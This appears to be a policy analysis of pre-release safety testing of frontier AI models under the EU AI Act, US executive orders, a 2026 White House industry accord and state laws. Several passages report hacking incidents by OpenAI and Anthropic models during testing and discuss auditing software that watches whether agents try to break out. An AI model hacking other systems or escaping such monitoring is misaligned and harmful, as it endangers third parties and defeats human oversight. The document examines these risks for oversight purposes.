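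Without a method, a cautious regulator might demand too little for fear of losing in court, and a provider can't easily prove that a demand is excessive. EU courts give regulators some discretion over complex technical questions, which probably favours the AI Office. Researchers could help by reporting the burden of each new test along with its results, as the Holistic Agent Leaderboard does with costs.

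### Cost, confidentiality and small providers

Companies complained about the burden of the AI Act, mostly its high-risk rules, when the Commission consulted them in 2025. The European Parliament and Council cite implementation costs as a reason for changing the Act, but the amending law's explanation of its aims gives no figures for the cost of complying with any part of it.

The Code's numbers allow a rough estimate of the cost of evaluation under Article 55. If a provider assigns five people to each of the four named risks for 20 business days, the work takes 400 person-days and costs €400,000 at an assumed €1,000 a day. Outside evaluators doing the same amount of work would bring the total to €800,000. A large trial with human participants, like the $1.9 million biology study described earlier, would raise it to roughly €2.5 million. This estimate leaves out computing, security and paperwork,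 so the true cost could be a few times higher.

Even so, €2.5 million is only a few per cent of what it costs to train a leading model. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million, so even a 1% chance of the maximum fine would cost it more on average than the tests. Delay is a more serious objection, because twenty business days is longer than companies usually leave between finishing a model and releasing it. Providers can reduce the delay by preparing tests in advance and running them in parallel, but they can't run the final tests until the model is finished.

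**Confidentiality** is a concern because thorough testing requires access to what companies protect most closely. The Code may give evaluators access to a model's internal calculations, its training data and a version without safeguards. A leak could reveal trade secrets or help someone misuse the model, and according to the Code, wider access can create security risks.

The Act requires authorities to keep trade secrets confidential, and outside evaluators must have proper security and agree to protect commercial information. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since August 2026, also covers confidential information in the AI Office's own evaluations. These rules address the worry about trade secrets fairly well, but a security risk remains because every additional person with access is another possible source of a leak.

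Small providers worry that they will face duties designed for the largest companies, and the usual reply is that the duties scale with capacity. Under the Code, small and medium-sized companies can write less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations. They can also reuse earlier work if a new model is no riskier than one they have already assessed. METR (2025) has published a free template for the safety framework that every signatory must write. The template reduces the work of writing a framework, but it could also make it easier to produce one backed by little actual safety work.

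This reply is only partly convincing. The Code relaxes reporting more than testing, so a small provider still needs state-of-the-art evaluations and qualified staff. This is reasonable, because a dangerous model is no safer when a small company makes it. Few small companies can afford to train such a model today. If computing gets cheaper and the threshold stays at 10²⁵, the rules will cover more of them, including some whose models are far behind the best. Raising the threshold would help those companies more than simpler reporting would.

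### The postponed rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act's high-risk rules are closer to the cases of hiring software and medical devices. They apply to AI systems used for certain sensitive purposes, including hiring, and to AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the first group and a year later for the second. On 8 July 2026, the European Parliament and Council postponed the first date by 16 months and the second by 12.

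Their two main reasons were that the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply weren't ready, and that many EU countries hadn't set up the authorities to enforce the rules. The deadline for member states to tell the Commission about their national contact points was August 2025, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese news outlet Yicai.

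The case for delay is reasonable, because without standards each company would have to guess what counts as an adequate test, and some would pay for the wrong one. But in the meantime, people who apply for jobs or loans lack the protection these rules were meant to provide.

The amended law also gives companies a reason to launch early. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the new deadline, it can generally keep selling the same type and model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. A company with a product nearly ready in late 2027 could avoid the new requirements by releasing it a few weeks sooner, possibly with less testing than it had planned.

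The postponement doesn't affect Article 55. The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models come from a different part of the Act, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out.

### Are providers testing more?

The most direct evidence comes from the regulator. The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it. The AI Office spent the first year receiving information from them and discussing how to improve their practices. These discussions may well have led to better tests, but the Commission doesn't say which tests changed, and it has an interest in showing that its approach works.

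Outside evidence doesn't settle the question either. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compared the Code's requirements with the practices of eight AI companies in November 2025. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, made a similar comparison for elicitation. Both comparisons are useful baselines, but they date from three months after the duties began, so they can't show what the companies would have done without the law. Some of the eight have also made voluntary commitments in the United States, and more capable models would have given companies reasons to test more anyway.

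Events in the summer of 2026 suggest that some practices still fell short. After the two hacking incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report that Constantin describes. In September, a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

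Incident reporting may have failed too. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. The incident happened in July, before the AI Office could issue fines.

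The AI Act may not apply to either incident, because both happened during testing. Constantin reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing. But Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from a model's development, and the Code applies throughout a model's life. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office could penalise a provider for testing a released model badly, but might be unable to act when a test of an unreleased model goes wrong.

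The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as 1 September and lists more than 30 recipients. Many of the recipients probably have no model with systemic risk, since Mätzler notes that providers with such models got extra questions about Article 55. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. The answers should show the AI Office how much outside testing is done, but the Office has no general duty to publish them.

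The law's success will depend mainly on whether the AI Office rejects weak evaluations. The Office is better placed to do so than New York City's consumer department, because it can demand examples of a model's answers and run its own tests. But it needs enough skilled people to use these powers. The experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted 100 staff in the Office's safety unit. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, found the Office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

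The AI Office has also opened a secure channel for people who work with AI providers to report possible violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). In New York, enforcement relied on complaints from job applicants, who usually couldn't tell whether an employer had broken the law. An engineer at an AI company is much more likely to know if the company skipped a test or ignored a bad result.

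## Voluntary testing of frontier models in the United States

No federal law in the United States requires a company to test a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) before releasing it, though European Union law does. American companies have mostly made promises to the White House instead, under two presidents with very different views on regulation.

### Early promises and the 2024 debate

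Fifteen AI companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The commitments included internal and external security testing before release. In October 2023, Biden also signed an executive order with some testing and reporting requirements for developers. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, as the law firm Linklaters notes in *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*.

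While Biden's order was in force, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, considered whether evaluations should be compulsory. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) favoured developing requirements for independent evaluations "where warranted", because they would be a check on false claims and encourage better testing.

AI companies disagreed about whether testing should be voluntary. OpenAI told NTIA that voluntary commitments should be enough for issues such as pre-deployment testing. NTIA lists Anthropic among those that recommended compulsory red-teaming of models that might have dangerous capabilities. GovAI, a research centre, wanted outside audits both before and after release. BSA, a software trade group, preferred compulsory impact assessments, which companies would write themselves.

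Opponents mostly objected to the lack of standards and the cost. The US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre put the price of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars", while a group that works on certification called the cost modest compared with development. That is clearly true for frontier models, because a $500,000 audit would add at most 1% to a training bill of $50 million to $100 million. The same audit could cost a small firm more than it spent on building its product. NTIA thought the costs could be managed, for example by letting auditors run specific queries on a company's data without obtaining all of it.

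Congress didn't turn any of this into a requirement, so after January 2025 federal policy again relied on companies' promises.

### Did companies cut testing time?

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to evaluate its newest models, compared with months for earlier ones. People familiar with the testing blamed competition for the shorter time. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and that automation had made its tests more efficient.

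METR tested OpenAI's o3 model before its release that month and said it had relatively little time for the tests. This is better evidence than an anonymous complaint because METR was describing its own work. But both accounts are about OpenAI, so they can't show that leading companies in general cut their testing.

OpenAI's defence is also partly reasonable, since running tasks in parallel can make tests much faster without making them less thorough, as on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Automation helps much less when testers must work out what to look for, and a week of automated tests will not reveal a problem that takes two months to notice.

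### Why delaying alone is expensive

In practice, the cost of delay depends on what competitors do, although the model in the introduction treated it as fixed. Suppose two companies are about to release similar AI models. Thorough testing delays a release by a month, which costs the company $20 million in sales, but it also catches flaws early, which saves an expected $50 million. If only one company delays, it also loses $100 million of business to the other. The table shows one company's expected gain, using these invented figures.

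| | Competitor tests | Competitor skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | +$30 million | −$70 million |
| Company skips the test | +$100 million | $0 |

Each company is better off skipping the test, whatever its competitor does. Both therefore skip it and gain nothing, although each would be $30 million better off if both tested. If less than $30 million in business would move between them, each company would test regardless of what the other did.

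A test can also lead to further delay if it finds a flaw. If the test takes four weeks and has a one in four chance of finding a flaw that takes 12 weeks to fix, the expected delay is seven weeks and the worst case is 16. The company could release the model without fixing the flaw, but knowing about it would add to the company's legal risk, as it does for employers that audit their hiring software.

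OpenAI acknowledged this competitive pressure in April 2025, when it added to its safety framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly.

Competitors could avoid the problem by agreeing to test at the same time. However, each would gain most by breaking the agreement while the other kept it, so they need a way to check on each other. Real companies have more reason to cooperate than the table shows, since they release models repeatedly and a disaster at one company could damage all of them. They do run tests, but it is unclear how much they test when a competitor is about to launch.

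### The June 2026 executive order

Federal policy changed after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation of frontier models.

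The order gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for early government access to models. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government would choose together.

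A draft from May allowed up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The American framework's limit of 30 days is about as long as the 20 business days that are suitable for most tests under the EU's Code of Practice. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer could offer a week and still be within the framework.

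The order is also narrower than the EU's rules. Its benchmarks cover cyber capabilities, but not help with biological weapons, loss of human control or manipulation. Agencies share the results with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so customers may never see them. It also isn't obvious what developers get in return for taking part, and Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reports that this uncertainty raises doubts about whether the scheme will work.

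### Voluntary, or licensing in practice?

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, forcing the company to withdraw them. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners instead of the public. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

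Adam Conner sets out this sequence in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, and argues that the programme is voluntary "in name only". In his view, the government doesn't need a licensing law because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), similarly describes the order as a de facto involuntary licensing regime.

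The opposite argument is mainly legal. An article on the website Just Security points out that the administration couldn't lawfully create a permit system without authority from Congress, and predicts that courts would quickly block an attempt. This is a good reason to doubt that a formal system will follow, but it doesn't settle what happens informally. The Commerce Department used an existing power against Anthropic, and OpenAI agreed to a request, so there was no permit rule for a court to strike down in either case.

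"Licensing in practice" seems a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6, since OpenAI wanted an open launch but waited for the government's agreement. It is less clear that the same will apply to every later model. Anthropic's models returned on 1 July (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, Lawfare, 2026). OpenAI said it did not think this kind of access process should become "the long-term default", according to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) by the risk analysis firm RANE.

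The arrangement is a poor way to encourage testing. A normal licence has published criteria, so a company knows which tests it has to pass. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but didn't publish it. On 9 September, a group of advocates urged Trump to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). In October, Conner was still asking which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban could reduce testing by foreign governments, whose evaluators might find something that American ones miss.

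Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government had done no preparatory work, hired none of the necessary experts and ended up with an "almost vibes-based" approval system, according to PYMNTS. Companies have also complained, and PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some in the industry would now prefer Biden-style regulation.

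Secret criteria also make it hard to rule out favouritism. The Center for American Progress notes that the Defense Department has been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The government restricted OpenAI's model as well, which is evidence against simple favouritism, but the companies' competitors cannot check whether it applied the same standard to both.

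### The September accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, after that summer's hacking incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, Trump and a group of technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. The companies also promised to try to keep their tools from hacking into other systems.

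The frontier AI safety accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "almost like a constitution". Free Press Journal's *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) describes four layers of safeguards: technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the deal for companies as "police yourselves".

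The accord set no dates. On 3 December, the administration's AI task force met the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) and agreed on the deadlines below (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| What each company agreed to do | Due |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
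| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Put minimum standards for the controls into effect | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to have independent board members review its compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Public dates make the promises easier to check. By January, for example, anyone can ask whether a company has named an auditor. The dates are also the same for six competing companies. Otherwise, a company could lose ground to the others by keeping the joint promise.

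But none of the five commitments requires a company to test a model before release, and meeting them is unlikely to delay a launch. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, release a model in February and receive the report in the summer. Microsoft also develops frontier models but isn't one of the six signatories, so a signatory that delayed a launch could still lose customers to it.

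The audits are also narrow in subject. The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post). That is a sensible response to the summer's incidents, but it leaves out bias, privacy and most of the other social harms that developers' reports cover badly.

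Auditing a company's controls also differs from testing its model. An auditor might confirm that software watches an agent's network connections and alerts staff when something looks wrong. Somebody has to run the agent many times to learn how often it tries to break out, or how often the software misses an attempt. The accord's wording could cover either audits or tests, and audits cost much less.

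### Who chooses the auditors, and what they can do

Under the accord, the companies hire their own auditors, which Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, calls a loophole. The accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). A developer could hire a firm that helped design the controls under review. It could also agree a scope that leaves out the major risks, and customers might read the favourable report as approval of the whole system.

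*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) adds that without rules, careless auditors can undercut careful ones. A thorough audit takes more staff and is more likely to find something embarrassing. If customers and regulators can't tell a thorough audit from a careless one, a developer has little reason to pay more for the thorough one. One commenter had already told NTIA that market incentives, if they had any effect, would probably favour lax audits. There is some support for this worry from New York City's hiring law, under which one auditor never published a failing result.

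Both writers would gain from rules that favour established firms like theirs, but their diagnosis is still convincing. Desai's remedies include minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of auditors' work. These would probably remove the worst auditors, but the developer would still choose and pay the firm that judges it. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but regulation and the threat of lawsuits keep those auditors in check, and AI auditors face much less of either.

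The supply of audits is another difficulty. A Japanese study group on AI audits described an early version of this problem in 2023, when neither auditors nor companies were seeking audits. It recommended designing institutions for audits, training auditors and updating the audits as the technology changed. These recommendations suggest why the market was slow to start. Auditors and companies each have reason to wait for the other, because an auditor who approves a system without an accepted standard risks blame if it later fails, and a company that pays for an audit gets a report that few customers know how to value.

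The accord creates demand for auditors from six large clients, but it can't increase the number of auditors in the four weeks between the December meeting and the first deadline. Desai explains that the work needs both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how attackers might use them, and assurance professionals, who know how to check a company's controls and evidence. Neither group can assess everything. A few specialist organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, have done much of the published outside testing of frontier models, and METR's post on laboratory trials suggests that skilled people are already scarce.

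Accounting firms are starting to enter the market. According to Desai, the American accountants' professional body and the company AIUC now offer a joint service. It combines a SOC 2 examination, a standard check of how a company protects data, with technical tests of AI agents that AIUC repeats every quarter. Quarterly tests matter because a yearly audit could describe a model that the audited company has already replaced.

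Evaluators' access to frontier models may be improving. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but that many questions remain about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is aptly titled, because an evaluator can spend weeks inside a company and still learn little if the company controls which questions the evaluator may ask. The accord leaves the terms of access to each developer and its auditor.

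An auditor's findings can't stop a release either. The accord expects the internal team to deal with any risks the auditor finds, and an independent board committee to oversee the response. Desai writes that the developer must then decide whether to do more tests, fix the problem or restrict the release. A determined committee could insist on a delay, but its members also answer to shareholders, who lose money when a release is delayed. So far, the committee has agreed only to "aim" to meet by the end of January. The government could act against a dangerous model, as it did with Anthropic's, but it would first have to learn of the problem, and the published deadlines don't require auditors to report to the government.

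### What California and New York require

Some states have turned parts of these promises into law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its main duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year.

These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

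SB 53 doesn't set a minimum testing time or a score that a model must reach, and a developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. But the law lets the state fine a developer that breaks its own framework, so a company that publishes a promise to test for a month would have a legal reason to keep it. But the fines also give companies a reason to promise less, and companies can weaken a framework later if they publish the change and a justification.

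New York's similar RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. For a company with billions of dollars in revenue, these fines are small compared with the money it would lose by falling behind a competitor. Publication may have a bigger effect, because competitors, journalists and customers can compare what each company says it tested.

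Neither law requires the kind of independent audit the accord promises. That may change, since California is among the governments that now want compulsory audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

### The argument over compulsory testing

Supporters of voluntary testing say the methods aren't ready for a mandate. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, told NTIA that requiring independent audits would be premature. HRPA, which commented on AI in employment, said there were no mature and accepted standards for evaluating bias. The Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, wanted industry to assess itself without uniform requirements. The flaws in today's benchmarks support the claim that the methods aren't ready. If the law had required a particular test in 2024, companies might still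 have to run it even though all their models can pass it.

They can also point to speed. The administration went from the summer's hacking incidents to a signed accord in a couple of months, and set the first deadline for three months after that. The EU, by contrast, had to postpone its rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards weren't finished. Trump's order presents light regulation as a reason for America's lead in AI, and a slow approval process could give foreign competitors time to catch up.

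The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, raises a different objection, that a government that vets models before release could extract concessions from companies, beginning with reasonable requests and moving on to controlling what models can output. The events of June make this easier to believe. But they are a better argument against secret, discretionary approval than against a published testing rule, because a company can more easily challenge a demand that goes beyond a published rule than an informal request.

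Supporters of mandatory testing doubt that companies will keep voluntary commitments when doing so becomes expensive. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American trade unions, told NTIA that voluntary evaluations were insufficient. Another commenter said companies have little incentive to commission outside audits unless the law or their customers demand them. ARC, the research group whose evaluation team became METR, said it could be important to require tests for dangerous capabilities before a company trains or releases a model much more capable than existing ones. A proposal that NTIA cites would set a minimum length for testing, including a minimum for outside testers. That would most directly address the problem of one company delaying alone, because its competitors would have to wait too.

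Events in 2026 have strengthened this side. After the hacking incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said that voluntary company reports had "proven insufficient" and called for compulsory incident reporting backed by powers to investigate. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society, though a poll is better evidence of demand for a rule than of whether the rule would work.

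Some proposals would keep much of what the administration has built. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the June order provides the "scaffolding" for a workable system but fails to make it mandatory. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to set clear requirements for frontier models and give the executive a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and judicial review. Such a law could let an agency choose the benchmarks and replace them as models improve. This would answer much of the objection that testing methods are immature, provided the agency could hire people who know when a test has stopped being useful.
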